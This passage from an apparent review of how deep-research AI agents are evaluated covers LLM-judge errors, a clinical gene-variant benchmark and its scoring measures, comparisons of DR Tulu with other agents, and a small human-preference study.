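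Other mistakes clearly come from the judge. Two judges labeled a film's box-office figure as fabricated, Qwen3 because it misread a Chinese unit and inflated the number tenfold. Both reports contained the same figure, but the judges penalized only one of them for it. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked a report with no references above one with 40. Its explanation listed the report's precise figures as a strength while noting that the citations might not be real. Combining judges from different model families could reduce errors like these, since many of them are typical of one model, but it would not help when every judge departs from the rubric in the same way.

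### Clinical questions with expert answers

Shao and colleagues' GeneticDiseasesQA is closer to a real use. Its 47 questions concern 24 disease-causing gene variants and what they mean for a type of gene therapy. One question is whether a variant makes a protein lose its function, gives it a harmful new one, or makes it interfere with the healthy copy. Medical and genetics specialists had already assessed these variants, and two of them had agreed on each answer. For agents that used the team's own search tools, the team blocked the paper containing those answers from the results.

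GPT-4.1 scored each report on four measures:

| Measure | What counts |
|---|---|
| Final answer | The share of the experts' one to three key facts that the report mentions |
| Evidence quality | Whether the cited statements include the requested kind of evidence, such as tests on patients' cells |
| Evidence support | The share of cited claims that the source supports |
| Evidence synthesis | Whether at least one statement relates several sources to each other |

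DR Tulu was competitive with the commercial systems on the three evidence measures, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search gave correct final answers more often. A report can therefore support its claims well with citations and still miss the fact that a clinician needs. A citation reward doesn't address this, because it checks only the claims in the report.

DR Tulu also beat Qwen3-8B with the same search tools on all four measures. That comparison combines the effects of the cold start and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that a higher reward produced better clinical reports.

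Even the final-answer measure can differ from what a clinician needs. A printed DR Tulu answer about a variant of the gene CACNA1A gives a harmful new function as the most likely mechanism, then lists loss of function and interference with the healthy copy as possible contributors. A judge that only checked whether the report mentions the experts' answer could give credit whichever of the three mechanisms the experts had chosen. The actual judge, GPT-4.1, had separate instructions for each question, which may have been stricter. The answer also states that the search found no direct laboratory tests of this variant, which is useful to know but isn't one of the four measures.

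### What people preferred

Zhu and colleagues had three evaluators with research experience compare reports from DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu-8B on 30 questions. The evaluators didn't know which agent had written which report, and each agent's report came first equally often. By majority vote, they preferred DeepRubric-8B's reports on all three dimensions, most clearly on factual and evidential support.

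The two agents score almost the same on the automatic benchmarks, with identical scores for comprehensiveness and depth on DeepResearch Bench. The evaluators may have noticed better factual support, which those scores don't measure directly. But 30 questions is a small sample. Without ties, one agent would have to win at least 21 of the 30 before a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time between equally good agents.

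Public votes offer a larger sample, though for different systems. *DR-Arena* (2026) ranks six commercial search agents automatically and compares the result with the ranking from Search Arena, where users vote on answers. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.94, which, with six agents and no ties, means they differ only in the order of two neighbouring agents. An automatic test can evidently rank different products much as users do, but this doesn't show that users would notice a gain of two or three points from a new reward.

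Even Lv and colleagues, who trained their rubric generator on experts' choices, left the final scoring of their agents to a judge model.

A more direct test would have specialists compare reports that the same agent wrote on the same questions before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which was which. They would need time to open the sources, and they should say which report they would rely on before seeing any rubric. Comparing their choices with the training reward would show how often they chose the report with the higher reward.
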